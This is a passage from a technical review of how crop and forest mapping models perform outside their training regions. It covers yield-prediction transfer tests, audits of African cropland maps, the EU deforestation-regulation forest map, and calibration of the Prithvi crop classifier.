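Similar failures occur within the United States, where poor labels and tiny fields can't explain them. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Crop Yield Prediction*, Chakravarty (2026) tested two neural networks on maize and soybean yields in more than 1,200 counties. The Department of Agriculture groups these counties into farm regions by climate, soil and terrain. GNN-RNN combines a county's weather history with that of its neighbours, and MMST-ViT uses weather and satellite images. Both networks trained on data from 2017–2021 and predicted yields for 2022.

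When a whole region was withheld, many configurations had a negative R². In some, the correlation was also negative, so counties with higher predictions tended to have lower yields. The Prairie Gateway, on the southern plains, was the hardest region to predict. A GNN-RNN trained on soybeans in the Heartland, the core of the Corn Belt, had an RMSE of 0.41 tonnes per hectare in the Heartland the next year and 1.30 in the Prairie Gateway (converted from bushels per acre).

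Chakravarty suggests several reasons for the difficulty in the Prairie Gateway. The region is hot and semi-arid, with large differences in elevation and noisier yield records. Many of its farmers irrigate, but the weather data don't include irrigation, so a model trained on rain-fed counties will overestimate the damage from a dry summer. That would be a concept shift, though Chakravarty didn't test it by adding irrigation data. Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with transfer, since a model trained in the Prairie Gateway itself had an error of 0.79 there, slightly worse than the 0.75 of a model trained on the Southern Seaboard.

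Chakravarty then tried three scenarios meant to resemble real use, each with three regions for training and a fourth for testing. The GNN-RNN's error was 3% to 59% higher than that of a model trained in the test region, and MMST-ViT's was 1% to 19% higher. GNN-RNN still had the lower error in all six comparisons, and MMST-ViT's error rose less because it was higher to begin with. The small drops of ridge regression in the African data call for the same caution, since the error in the new region matters to a user and the size of the drop does not.

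All three scenarios also have the Prairie Gateway among the training regions and never as the test region, so their results leave out the region where a forecast was most likely to fail.

### AlphaEarth far from its labels

Google DeepMind released AlphaEarth's embeddings as ready-made global layers, one per year, with 64 numbers for every 10-metre pixel. Its developers reported that the embeddings beat earlier kinds of input on 15 mapping tasks. According to *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the developers trained and scored the models in the same regions and period, so the tests couldn't show how well the embeddings transfer to other regions or periods.

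Ma and colleagues ran the missing tests for crop yields, using ordinary satellite and weather measurements as the baseline. The table shows their random-forest results for county yields alongside Goyal and colleagues' two crop-type transfers between the US and India. The baseline for crop type is the coefficients of a seasonal wave.

| Task and score | Trained on | Tested on | AlphaEarth | Conventional inputs |
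|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean yield, R² | US Corn Belt | Withheld state-years | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Soybean yield, R² | Western Corn Belt | Eastern Corn Belt | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Soybean yield, R² | Eastern Corn Belt | Western Corn Belt | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Maize yield, R² | Eastern Corn Belt | Western Corn Belt | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Soybean yield, R² | United States | Argentina | −2.13 | 0.27 |
| Crop type, macro F1 | United States | India | 0.326 | 0.493 |
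| Crop type, macro F1 | India | United States | 0.198 | 0.389 |

In the first row, Ma and colleagues withheld groups of counties from the same state and year, but the model could still train on that state in other years. It did about equally well with either kind of input. This test is stricter than random folds, but a developer who ran only this test would have had no reason to expect the result in Argentina. The R² there was −2.13, which means that the typical error was about 1.8 times the spread of the yields.

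The conventional inputs also performed poorly in Argentina. Their R² of 0.27 is for six years pooled together, and within single years R² was between −0.29 and 0.04 in five of the six. Most of the 0.27 therefore seems to come from telling good years from bad ones. That could be useful to a grain trader, but less so to an official who needs to know which counties had a poor harvest.

Goyal's results include an even clearer case of a careful test giving a misleading result. When the researchers withheld one US county at a time, AlphaEarth inputs did best, with an average macro F1 of 0.34 against 0.22 to 0.27 for the conventional inputs. Anyone who used that result to choose inputs for India would have picked the ones that did worse there. The Indian data cover only one year, and 94% of the plots are in Uttar Pradesh, but the seasonal wave also did best in the opposite direction.

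AlphaEarth did better than conventional inputs in some transfers. Models trained in the west to map how much cropland farmers till lightly scored an R² of 0.43 in the east with AlphaEarth, compared with 0.21 with conventional inputs. AlphaEarth was also slightly ahead when models trained in the east mapped cover crops in the west. Ma and colleagues suggest that these practices may depend less on the ecological region than yields do.

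### Why richer inputs can transfer worse

A detailed embedding of a place contains information about the soil, terrain and climate as well as the crop. Within one region, that extra information improves predictions, because better soils have higher yields. But a model fitted to the region's labels cannot separate the associations that will hold elsewhere from those that won't.

Say that one input, g, is the crop's peak greenness, and another, s, describes the terrain and runs from 0 to 1 in the training region with an average of 0.5. The fitted model is

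yield = 1 + 2g + 1.5s

and it beats a model with g alone. In the new region, s is −0.5 everywhere and has nothing to do with yield, while greenness works as before. Every prediction is now 1.5 tonnes too low. If yields there have a standard deviation of 0.8 tonnes, R² can't be higher than 1 − 1.5²/0.8², or about −2.5, even if the model ranks the counties perfectly. The model with g alone would have had no such problem. (A random forest can't extrapolate along a line like this, but it would treat the new counties like whichever training counties had the lowest s, which may be just as wrong.)

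There is some evidence that this happens with AlphaEarth. Ma and colleagues plotted the embeddings of eastern and western counties and found that they hardly overlapped except near the boundary between the two regions. Goyal and colleagues found that the distribution of the embeddings shifted much more between the US and India than that of NDVI did. Ma and colleagues suggest that the cause is AlphaEarth's pretraining, in which the model had to reproduce elevation and the local gravity field and also learned from Wikipedia articles about each location. All of these describe the place more than a given year's crop. But nobody has retrained AlphaEarth without them, so this explanation remains a guess.

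Mismatched calendars may also explain part of the failure in Argentina and India. The annual embeddings follow the calendar year, but Argentine soybeans grow from about November to April, and India's winter crops also grow across the new year. A single annual layer would then combine the end of one season with the start of the next. Conventional inputs avoid this problem if the researcher picks the right months. The mismatch would not explain the failure between the eastern and western Corn Belt, where the seasons are nearly the same.

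### Transfers that worked

CropGlobe, Tong and Wang's dataset of eight countries, provides the strongest evidence against the view that models generally transfer poorly. They trained classifiers for up to six crops in one country and ran them in another without using the second country's labels for training. Their network, CropNet, was the most accurate in every transfer. The table gives overall accuracy for some of these transfers.

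| Trained in | Tested in | Seasonal wave | AlphaEarth | CropNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Belgium | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| France | United Kingdom | 62% | 94% | 96% |
| France | United States | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| United States | France | 52% | 62% | 88% |
| France | China | 75% | 40% | 83% |
| United States | Australia | 65% | 46% | 88% |
| United States | Argentina | 54% | 29% | 75% |
| France | Argentina | 46% | 28% | 77% |

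CropNet is a small network, with about a million parameters. Its input is a grid with ten rows, one for each satellite band, and a column for every five days of the growing season. The network slides filters over this grid, each covering three neighbouring bands and three neighbouring dates, and then averages the responses over the whole grid. A pattern such as a sudden rise in near-infrared light therefore has much the same effect on the output whether it occurs in June or July.

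Tong and Wang also distorted the examples during training by shifting the season by up to 30 days, stretching or compressing it, and scaling the brightness up and down along a smooth curve. When the model was trained on French data and tested in the United States, these distortions raised accuracy from 73% to 80%, and shifting the season accounted for most of the gain. They helped less when the training data came from the United States, which already has a wide range of climates.

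The comparison between networks suggests that a network's design matters more than the data it receives. When trained in France and tested in China, an ordinary neural network was 45% accurate, while CropNet, before the distortions, was 80% accurate with the same five-day measurements. Simpler inputs also don't always transfer better. The seasonal wave, which did best between the US and India, did badly here even between France and the United Kingdom, where AlphaEarth did well. AlphaEarth did worst in the Southern Hemisphere, but the calendar problem applies there too, because Tong and Wang shifted the other inputs by six months for southern countries and used AlphaEarth's 2023 layer unchanged. Presto, another foundation model, did not have this disadvantage and still scored only 33% to 45% across hemispheres.

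Some features of the experiment make CropNet's scores optimistic. Tong and Wang removed crop classes and US states with less reliable labels and sampled only pixels at least 30 metres inside the mapped areas, which excluded many difficult pixels. They also chose the May–November window after comparing scores on the transfers themselves, which a mapmaker in a country with no labels couldn't do. They didn't test a low-income country, and they expect transfer to be harder in sub-Saharan Africa, where farmers often grow crops together and maize yields in some areas are below the lowest in their data.

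A transferred model may also be worth using even if it does worse than a local one. In *RainShift*, Harder, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) trained models on regions mainly in the Global North to turn coarse rainfall data into detailed maps, then tested them in places such as the Amazon Basin and the Horn of Africa. The error was up to 30% higher than with local training when the models were trained on only one region, and up to 17% higher when they were trained on twelve. But nearly all of them beat simple interpolation of the coarse data, usually by 30% to 50%, so a transferred model would be an improvement for a country that would otherwise use interpolation. Adjei's comparison with the mean of the other countries also tests a model against a simple alternative, and there the gain was tiny.

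### How many local labels restore accuracy

A mapmaker who can collect a few labels in the new region can fine-tune a foreign model instead of choosing between it and a local one. Fine-tuning means briefly continuing the model's training on local examples.

Pandžić and colleagues did this with nine crops in Slovenia and Vojvodina, a province of Serbia about 420 km away. Slovenian farmers have to declare their crops, and these declarations provided 159,533 labelled parcels. Serbia has no such rule, and field surveys there produced 2,399. They used 15% of the Serbian parcels for training, another 15% to check the training, and the remaining 70%, about 1,680 parcels, for the test.

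| Model | F1 in Serbia |
|---|---|
| Slovenian random forest, unchanged | 46% |
| Slovenian Transformer, unchanged | 67% |
| Best model trained only on Serbian parcels | 84% |
| Slovenian random forest with added Serbian trees | 87% |
| Slovenian Transformer, fine-tuned | 91% |

About 720 local parcels were enough to turn a poor model into one that beat a purely local model by seven points. The 91% is likely somewhat high for Vojvodina as a whole, because the surveyors preferred large, uniform parcels, averaging 23 hectares, and the split assigned parcels at random, so a test parcel could be next to a training parcel.

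The result seems to conflict with that of Chang and colleagues, who found that adding foreign images to 900 South African ones made a model much worse. The order of training may explain the difference. Chang's model was trained on both sets at once, with the foreign images in the majority, while Pandžić's was trained on the local parcels alone at the end.

In *Inter-Continental Transfer of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Rice Mapping Model*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) pretrained a rice-mapping network on another continent and fine-tuned it for northeast China. The F-score was probably about 0.23 before fine-tuning, and it reached 0.850 with ten samples and 0.856 with fifty. A "sample" here is almost certainly an image tile with every pixel labelled, since the network labels whole images at once, so ten samples would take much more work than visiting ten fields. Rice is also easier to map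 than nine crops, because farmers flood the paddies and radar can detect the flooding.

The two studies differ on how much of the model needs retraining. Adjusting the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into crop names, was enough between Slovenia and Serbia. Yang and colleagues found that the features themselves no longer worked for rice when the model moved between continents, and they had to retrain the layers that produce them as well.

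Long and colleagues compared local training with transfer from another region at sites in the US soybean belt and Vojvodina. Local training usually gave the best results when there were around 3,000 local samples per class in an area of about 185 by 170 km. With far fewer samples, it became unstable and transfer worked better. Fine-tuning worked even between very different regions. Another method uses no local labels and trains the network to produce similar internal features for both regions. It worked when each crop looked much the same in both.

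All of these studies had many more labels for testing than a mapmaker in a new country would have. Pandžić's team tested on more than twice as many parcels as it used for tuning. Fine-tuning a model can take fewer labels than testing whether it worked. Someone with ten labelled tiles can fine-tune a model on all of them, and it may well work, but they would have none left to test the result.

### Leaf photographs from the laboratory and the field

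A model can also fail within its own region when conditions change. A well-known example in agriculture is the recognition of plant diseases from photographs. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection* (2016), Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé trained neural networks on PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,306 leaf photographs covering 14 crops and 26 diseases. Most showed a single leaf on a plain background, photographed under controlled conditions. The best network was 99.35% accurate on withheld photographs from the same collection, but only about 31% accurate on pictures from other sources, taken under different conditions. Guessing among the 38 classes would have been right less than 3% of the time, so the network had learned something about disease, but far less than the first score suggested.

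Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering Bias in the PlantVillage Dataset*, found one likely reason. A model given only eight background pixels from each photograph still predicted the right class 49% of the time. Photographs of the same disease evidently tended to share a background or lighting, and random folds put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. The forest maps of central Africa had the same flaw, with location in place of photo session. Withholding every photograph from a session would be the equivalent of withholding a country.

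In *A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis* (2019), Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues put their model into a phone app and tested it on 720 diseased leaflets in a field in Tanzania. For leaflets with pronounced symptoms, the F1 score was 32% lower than in the original test, mainly because recall fell, meaning the app missed more diseased leaves. For a farmer deciding whether to pull up a plant, missing a diseased leaf is probably a worse mistake than flagging a healthy one.

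## Independent checks of published cropland and forest maps

Anyone with reference data can test a public map without having the model or its training data. Ideally, the reference data come from a probability sample of the country in question.

### How an audit works

Kerner and colleagues tested 11 cropland maps in eight African countries as follows:

1. They drew random points within each country's borders. In Mali, where cropland is scarce, they divided the land into four bands of average greenness and drew equal numbers of points from each, hoping to include more fields.
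2. At least two trained people labelled every point from satellite images covering each month of the growing season, mainly with 3-metre pixels. They marked a point as cropland if they could see sowing, growth or harvest there within a year. They did not know how any of the maps classified it.
3. The team discarded every point on which the labellers disagreed, which left 3,386.
4. They compared each map with the labels, weighted the errors by area and calculated standard errors.

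Nobody visited the fields, and the discarded points were probably harder than average, so the scores may be slightly generous.

Weighting points by area matters most when some kinds of land have more than their share of points. Suppose a map marks 10% of a country as cropland, and an auditor checks 100 points on the marked land and 100 on the rest. Seventy of the first hundred are actually cropland, as are five of the second. An unweighted count gives a recall of 70/75, or 93%. But each point in the second hundred represents nine times as much land as a point in the first. Correctly mapped cropland covers 0.10 × 0.70 = 7% of the country and missed cropland covers 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%, so the weighted recall is 7/11.5, or 61%. Precision is still 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 99), or about 4.6 percentage points.

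### Eleven cropland maps in eight countries

The averages in this table include a combined map that marks a pixel as cropland when at least six of the 11 maps do.

| Country | Points | Cropland points | Average F1 | Best single map | Worst single map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 107 | 43 | 0.71 | Digital Earth Africa, 0.85 | Dynamic World, 0.42 |
| Tanzania | 1,201 | 431 | 0.62 | Nabil, 0.77 | Esri, 0.29 |
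| Malawi | 154 | 31 | 0.60 | WorldCover, 0.76 | Dynamic World, 0.23 |
| Togo | 182 | 51 | 0.58 | Digital Earth Africa and WorldCover, 0.79 | Esri, 0.20 |
| Zambia | 489 | 20 | 0.58 | Esri, 0.75 | GlobCover, 0.20 |
| Kenya | 573 | 36 | 0.56 | GLAD, 0.75 | GlobCover, 0.29 |
| Uganda | 233 | 26 | 0.44 | GLAD, 0.57 | GlobCover, 0.31 |
| Mali | 447 | 10 | 0.21 | Digital Earth Africa, 0.46 | Esri, 0.00 |

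Esri's map had the highest F1 of the 11 maps in Zambia and the lowest in Mali, Tanzania and Togo, so a high score in one country is a weak reason to use a map in another. WorldCover (from the European Space Agency), GLAD (from the University of Maryland) and the combined map tied for the highest average F1, at 0.65.

Some of these figures come from very few cropland points. The country rows add up to 648 points, two-thirds of them in Tanzania, although the paper prints a total of 740. Mali has only ten, and Digital Earth Africa's map apparently found nine of them, which is compatible with a true recall from about 55% to nearly 100%. Esri's map found none, which is compatible with a recall of up to about 30%, so it misses most Malian cropland but may contain some. Kerner's published formulas also weight points only by the map's own classes, which doesn't seem to correct for the extra points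 in Mali's greener bands.

The developers had published accuracy figures of their own, and comparing them with the audit shows which kinds of figure were informative.

| Map | Developers' figure | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Esri | 85% overall accuracy | 86% overall accuracy, 38% recall |
| Dynamic World (Google) | 88.9% accuracy for crops | 30% recall |
| GLAD | 96.5% accuracy in Africa | 88% accuracy |
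| Nabil | 94% precision in Africa | 51% precision |
| WorldCover | 71% precision and 51% recall in Africa | 72% precision and 65% recall |
| Digital Earth Africa | 84–90% accuracy in three African regions | 83–91% accuracy in Kenya, Togo and Malawi |

Except in the last row, the audit figures are averages over the eight countries, so the areas don't match exactly. Even so, Esri's figure for overall accuracy was about right, but users couldn't tell from it that the map missed most of the cropland. WorldCover's developers had published separate figures for cropland in Africa, so users who read them would have known roughly what to expect. Developers can therefore provide much of this information themselves if they report results by region and by class.

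In every country, all 11 maps agreed on cropland in fewer than 0.5% of pixels. In Rwanda, the maps split five against six on 24% of pixels. The first figure exaggerates the disagreement, because a single map that finds little cropland is enough to keep it near zero. The maps also differ in date, from 2009 to 2020, and in what they count as cropland. Some include fallow fields and plantations of coffee, tea or rubber, while the labellers counted only fields in active use. Some of the measured errors therefore come from different definitions, though a user looking for this season's crops would still get the wrong land.

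### Finer pixels and newer maps

African fields are often small and scattered, so researchers had expected finer satellite images to help. Across the 11 maps, the correlation between pixel size and F1 was −0.18, so finer maps did slightly better, but without the two coarsest maps it was +0.26, which favors coarser maps slightly. With so few maps, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.6 in either direction to stand out from chance, so neither figure shows whether finer images help.

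Of the four maps with 10-metre pixels, Digital Earth Africa found 81% of the cropland on average, WorldCover 65%, Esri 38% and Dynamic World 30%. Kerner and colleagues point out that Esri and Dynamic World classify single images or composites, without tracking how the land changes through the season. They also note that maps built region by region tended to outperform those from one global model. But WorldCover also comes from a global model and scored much higher than Esri and Dynamic World, so the missing seasonal information is probably the better explanation for their low scores.

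A newer map does not clearly improve on these results. *An annual cropland extent dataset for Africa at 30 m spatial resolution* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) maps African cropland for every year from 2000 to 2022. It reports 86% accuracy on other researchers' labels, including Kerner's 3,386 points and a larger crowdsourced set. WorldCover averaged 91% in Kerner's audit, but the test points differ, so we can't tell from these figures which map is more accurate. Overall accuracy also has the same weakness here as in Mali.

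Lou and colleagues trained their classifiers on places where existing maps agreed and where the land cover was uniform across a 150-metre square. This gives cleaner labels, but it probably leaves out many small fields, and mistakes shared by the existing maps can pass into the new one. Testing on outside labels is a good safeguard against both problems, as long as nobody trains on those labels. Kerner and colleagues, who provide such labels, ask mapmakers to use them only for final tests.

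### How the choice of map changes a crop report

Monitoring systems use a cropland map as a mask, averaging the greenness index NDVI over the pixels marked as cropland and comparing the result with a normal year. Suppose the NDVI of the real fields falls from 0.50 to 0.30 in a drought, a drop of 40%. If 40% of the area mapped as cropland is actually woodland that stays at 0.70, the average falls only from 0.58 to 0.46, or 21%, about half the real drop.

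Kerner and colleagues ran one satellite greenness dataset through all 11 cropland masks. GlobCover, an older map with 300-metre pixels, gave much higher readings than the others in Malawi, Tanzania, Rwanda and Zambia. Readings varied most between masks in Kenya, even though the maps agreed on 61% of Kenyan pixels, more than in any other country except Mali. Nearly all of those pixels were classed as land without crops, which a mask leaves out. The study compared levels of greenness, not departures from normal, so it doesn't show how many drought warnings would have changed.

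### The European Commission's forest map

Errors in cropland maps affect farmers through statistics and aid decisions, and errors in forest maps could affect their sales under the European Union's deforestation regulation. The regulation requires companies that import cattle products, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy or timber to show that the goods don't come from land deforested after 31 December 2020. Companies must supply the coordinates of the plots, which they and national authorities can compare with a map of the forest in 2020.

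The EU deforestation regulation (EUDR) applies to most companies from 30 December 2026, after two postponements, according to Mongabay's *Researchers find concerning gaps in global maps used for EUDR compliance* (2025). By September, a further delay looked unlikely, Condon reported in *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* (2026) after a briefing for Australian exporters.

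The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has made a map for this purpose. *GFC2020* (Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version of the map, which combines 35 existing datasets by fixed rules. The rules first collect all land that might be forest, then remove land with low trees, crops, plantations or buildings. The regulation does not define farmland as forest even if it has trees on it, so a plot of coffee shaded by tall trees counts as a farm, although it looks like forest from above. The rules removed 578 million hectares of tree cover, but only 2.45 million of those as agroforestry, the growing of crops among or under trees.

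The JRC tested this version by having thirteen experts, mostly its own, label 21,752 sample locations. A second group, mostly from outside the JRC, revisited 4,000 of them. The map was 91.5% accurate and missed 8% of the real forest. Of the land it marked as forest, 18% was something else, and in Africa the share was 24.6%.

The 18% applies to land that the map shows as forest, but a coffee grower needs to know the chance that the map shows an existing farm as forest. Van Noordwijk, Dewi and colleagues (2025) estimated this chance for Indonesia in *Beyond imperfect maps*. They overlaid the Commission's map on a 2010 land-cover map that distinguishes types of agroforestry and draws on extensive fieldwork. The table lists their results beside comparable rates from the JRC's own sample.

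| Land that is not forest | Share mapped as forest | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All non-forest land, worldwide | 8.6% | Bourgoin and colleagues |
| Sample points with farm trees, worldwide (unweighted) | about 20% | Bourgoin and colleagues |
| Tree crops grown alone, Indonesia | 35% | van Noordwijk and colleagues |
| Agroforests, Indonesia | 63% | van Noordwijk and colleagues |

The Indonesian figures are less certain than the JRC's. They come from comparing one map with another, not from a random sample, and they have no confidence intervals. Farmers may also have abandoned some agroforests between 2010 and 2020. The comparison seems to use the map's first version, before the JRC added more data on plantations.

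Other checks had similar results, though. Mongabay reports that when Germany's Thünen Institute looked at 600 Mexican coffee plots, many of them decades old, forest maps made three-quarters of them appear noncompliant. This was an early result about the available maps in general. *New mapping system ends farm mislabeling, protecting coffee and cacao trade*, from the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, reports that the Commission's map classifies more than half of the coffee zones in Colombia, China, Guatemala and Mexico as forest.

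Bourgoin and colleagues also compared their map with separate maps of tree crops. Only 6% of cocoa in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire overlapped with mapped forest, compared with 31% of rubber in the countries covered. But these figures include only pixels with at least a 90% probability of being that crop in the crop maps. Shaded cocoa is hard for any satellite model to recognise, so many of the plots at risk of being mapped as forest were probably missing. The overlap grew when the researchers lowered the threshold to 70%.

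### Which accuracy should the mapmaker report?

Van Noordwijk, in the open peer review of the *GFC2020* paper, asked for the map's accuracy on plots already known to produce coffee, cocoa or rubber before 2020. Several studies, some still unpublished, had found about 60% of such plots wrongly classified. The mapmakers replied that a map should be assessed over the area it was made to cover, in this case the world, and that no public global dataset of such plots exists.

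Their reply is right about sampling theory, and the JRC's sample estimates the accuracy of the whole map. But companies will mostly look up farms and managed forests, some of which lie in the landscapes where the map is weakest. Deserts and city centres raise the map's global accuracy score, but that doesn't help a coffee importer. The land companies will look up is therefore a small and unusual part of the area the map covers, and a fair test would draw its sample from that land. The lack of public plot data would make such a test difficult.

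### What the map's legal status changes

The Commission's map is not legally binding, and companies don't have to use it. A plot inside mapped forest needs further checking but does not automatically break the rules, and the company can support its case with local maps, dated photographs or land records. Bourgoin and colleagues therefore consider missed forest the more serious error, because later checks will probably catch land wrongly mapped as forest.

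Without that protection, the errors would add up quickly. Van Noordwijk and colleagues calculate that if the map has an 85% chance of being right about each plot, a shipment from ten plots has an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of containing at least one error. One declaration can cover up to a thousand plots. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but neighbouring farms tend to look alike, so real errors would cluster in some shipments and leave others with none.

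The legal status doesn't remove the cost of checking, which per bag of coffee is highest for small farms. Melvin Lippe, one of the Thünen researchers, told Mongabay that larger companies might avoid smallholders instead of checking their farms. A farmer could then lose a buyer even though no authority had rejected a shipment. Companies and authorities may also consult different maps and reach different conclusions. The Thünen team reviewed 21 global maps and found only two that covered every part of the regulation's definition of forest.

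The JRC has revised the map twice. *Mapping Global Forest Cover of the Year 2020*, which describes the first version, mentioned possible errors for cocoa, coffee and some rubber. The second version added data on plantations and shifting cultivation, but it also included more low-density forest. By van Noordwijk's figures, its total forest area was 12% above the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's estimate, compared with 9.3% for the first version.

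The third version is dated November 2025. *Methodology, Accuracy Assessment and Comparison* (Bourgoin et al., 2026) reports better accuracy and a very good match with the UN's global forest area. The totals can match even when the map has errors that cancel out, such as coffee farms marked as forest in one place and dry woodland missed in another. The checks in coffee and cocoa areas described above date from 2025, so they can't show whether the map now classifies shaded farms more accurately.

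### Who pays for audits and who acts on them

NASA Harvest, NASA's food-security programme, funded Kerner's audit. Five of its seven authors worked at the University of Maryland, which also produced GLAD, one of the maps that scored best on average. The labellers didn't see the maps' classifications, so favouritism is unlikely. Van Noordwijk's team had no specific funding, and the Commission's own scientists led the main test of its forest map.

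Exporters and buyers have paid for or supported other work. NCASI's *Accuracy Assessment of the Preliminary Global Forest* (2025) describes how American timber organisations and the US Forest Service audited a companion map of forest types. They were concerned that errors could block wood exports, and the Commission had published no accuracy figures. They tested the map against the country's forest inventory plots, and according to NCASI's *Briefing Notes*, its accuracy was too inconsistent to be of much use in checking forest degradation. Coffee growers in Guatemala are unlikely to have comparable data. For cocoa, ConfectioneryNews' *Ghana and Côte d’Ivoire’s cocoa maps more accurate than global datasets* (2025) covers a World Cocoa Foundation report in which the two countries' national maps were more accurate than the global ones. Audits therefore tend to happen where somebody has money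 at stake and good reference data, which may not be where the maps are worst.

The response to audits has been mixed. Koltiva, which sells software for tracing supply chains, adopted the second version of the Commission's map for its better performance, but the figures it cites are the JRC's global ones. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, whose partners include Google and the World Cocoa Foundation, has released about 100,000 reference points in Ghana and Vietnam. Cavano (2026) describes a project to map coffee in six East African countries, partly because coarse or inconsistent data can make shaded farms look like forest loss.

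It is less clear whether any food-monitoring system changed its cropland map because of Kerner's results. One of the 11 maps was built for ASAP, an early-warning system for crop failures. On average, only 47% of the land it marked as cropland was cropland, partly because the audit counted a whole 1-km pixel as cropland if crops covered at least 5% of it. Because the map was made for a working system, people had probably begun to rely on it before the audit. Few public maps get regular outside checks like the yearly ones on the EU's farm-payment monitoring.

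The forest audits had better timing, since researchers published them before the regulation applied, partly thanks to its postponements. Van Noordwijk and colleagues list the map's inadequacy among the points in the public debate around the first delay, alongside unfinished paperwork, diplomatic complaints and a shift in the European Parliament, so the map's errors may have contributed to that delay. Buyers can still change suppliers before the regulation applies, and an audit of the map wouldn't detect that.

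## Whether failure abroad can be detected without local labels

A mapmaker with no labels from a country can still download its satellite images, run a model on them and examine the outputs. If the images or outputs reliably indicated failure, the mapmaker could hold back a bad map with little extra work. Garg and colleagues proved that no method can detect failure reliably under every kind of shift, because no one can tell from images alone whether the relation between image and crop has changed. A method might still catch the most common failures, and in 2026 several research teams measured how well the available methods work.

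### One released model at 37 sites

Many users of crop models download a finished model and run it on their own region instead of training one. Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, tested this practice with Prithvi-EO-2.0, the successor to the model in Adjei's African test. Its developers had fine-tuned it on about 5,000 American samples to assign each 30-metre pixel to one of 13 classes, such as maize, winter wheat, forest or open water, using three images taken on different dates. Kolluru and colleagues ran the model with its weights frozen at 37 sites in 12 countries, chosen so that none matched the fine-tuning data in all three of region, cropping system and season.

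| Region | Sites | Overall accuracy | Macro F1 | Accuracy with 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| South America | 7 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Canada | 9 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Europe | 9 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

Kolluru and colleagues describe the four regions as a gradient of increasing distance from the training data. Geographic distance can't explain the order, because Canada borders the United States but scored below South America. By macro F1, Canada was the worst of the four and Europe was second.

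The last column, which adds the published gains to the original scores, suggests a better explanation for Canada's shortfall. The shorter list merges pairs of classes that the model often confused: forest with wetlands, alfalfa with fallow land, and sorghum with "other". With those pairs merged, every region except Europe scores nearly the same. Merging classes can never lower accuracy, so a gain alone means little, but Canada gained 19 points and the United States only 2. Much of Canada's shortfall therefore came from a few confusions, some of which, like forest with wetlands, don't involve crops.

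The reference data are also maps. The European map is 80.3% accurate according to its makers, so even a perfect model would score only about 0.80 against it. This can't explain a score of 0.40, but it means the regional averages aren't quite comparable. None of the sites is in Africa or Asia.

### The same fields in the wrong months

At eight of the sites, Kolluru and colleagues ran the model twice for the same place and year, changing only the dates of the images. One run used images from the local growing season, and the other used images from outside it. In the table, the first number in each cell is from the in-season run and the second is from the out-of-season run.

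| Site | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error | Dropout entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urbana, Illinois | 0.76 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.57 | 0.03 → 0.46 | 0.68 → 1.24 |
| Kearney, Nebraska | 0.84 → 0.36 | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.00 → 0.40 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 0.69 → 0.43 | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.06 → 0.19 | 0.77 → 1.09 |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 0.43 → 0.19 | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.19 → 0.42 | 1.10 → 1.17 |
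| Dimmitt, Texas | 0.46 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.11 → 0.30 | 1.26 → 1.36 |
| Rainy River, Ontario | 0.64 → 0.48 | 0.67 → 0.61 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.90 → 1.21 |
| Wichita Falls, Texas | 0.69 → 0.56 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.03 → 0.08 | 1.05 → 1.12 |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 0.56 → 0.53 | 0.59 → 0.56 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 1.14 → 1.32 |

Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, because no model can tell maize from soybeans before either has come up. F1 for the crop classes fell to between 12% and 19% of its in-season value, while classes such as open water kept 66% to 93%. The small drop in confidence is the more serious problem. At Urbana, the model classified about one pixel in ten correctly, but its average confidence was 0.57.

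If confidence exceeds accuracy in every group of pixels, the calibration error equals mean confidence minus overall accuracy. For Urbana, that is 0.565 − 0.102 = 0.463, which matches the published calibration error to three decimals. The same subtraction gives the out-of-season error at all eight sites, apart from rounding, so the model was overconfident across its whole range of confidence.

On a map, this produces large areas of confident error. Pixels that the model got wrong with a confidence of at least 0.50 covered 12% of the scene at Thizy and 51% at Kearney and Urbana. At Kearney, the model labeled 39% of the scene "other" with an average confidence of 0.77, and almost none of those labels were correct. The older, smaller Prithvi model had an average confidence of 0.46 for the same class. A user who deleted the low-confidence pixels would have kept most of the newer model's errors.

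Kolluru and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent decline between continents came from badly timed images. Their experiment shows that wrong dates can ruin a map, but not that the European maps used them. Even with images from the right season, the two European sites in the table scored 0.43 and 0.56, below three of the four American sites, so good timing evidently wasn't enough there.

### How dropout entropy works

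Kolluru and colleagues advise users to replace the model's ordinary confidence with a measure such as dropout entropy, which takes a few steps to compute:

1. During training, dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each step, so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Users normally switch it off, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on.
2. The user runs the same images through the network 20 times. Each pass zeroes a different random tenth of the values in the final layers and gives slightly different probabilities for the 13 classes.
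3. For each pixel, the user averages the 20 sets of probabilities.
4. The entropy of the average is H = −Σ p̄ ln p̄, summed over the classes, where p̄ is a class's average probability. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln 13, or about 2.56, when all 13 are equally likely.
5. Averaging H over the pixels gives one number for the scene.

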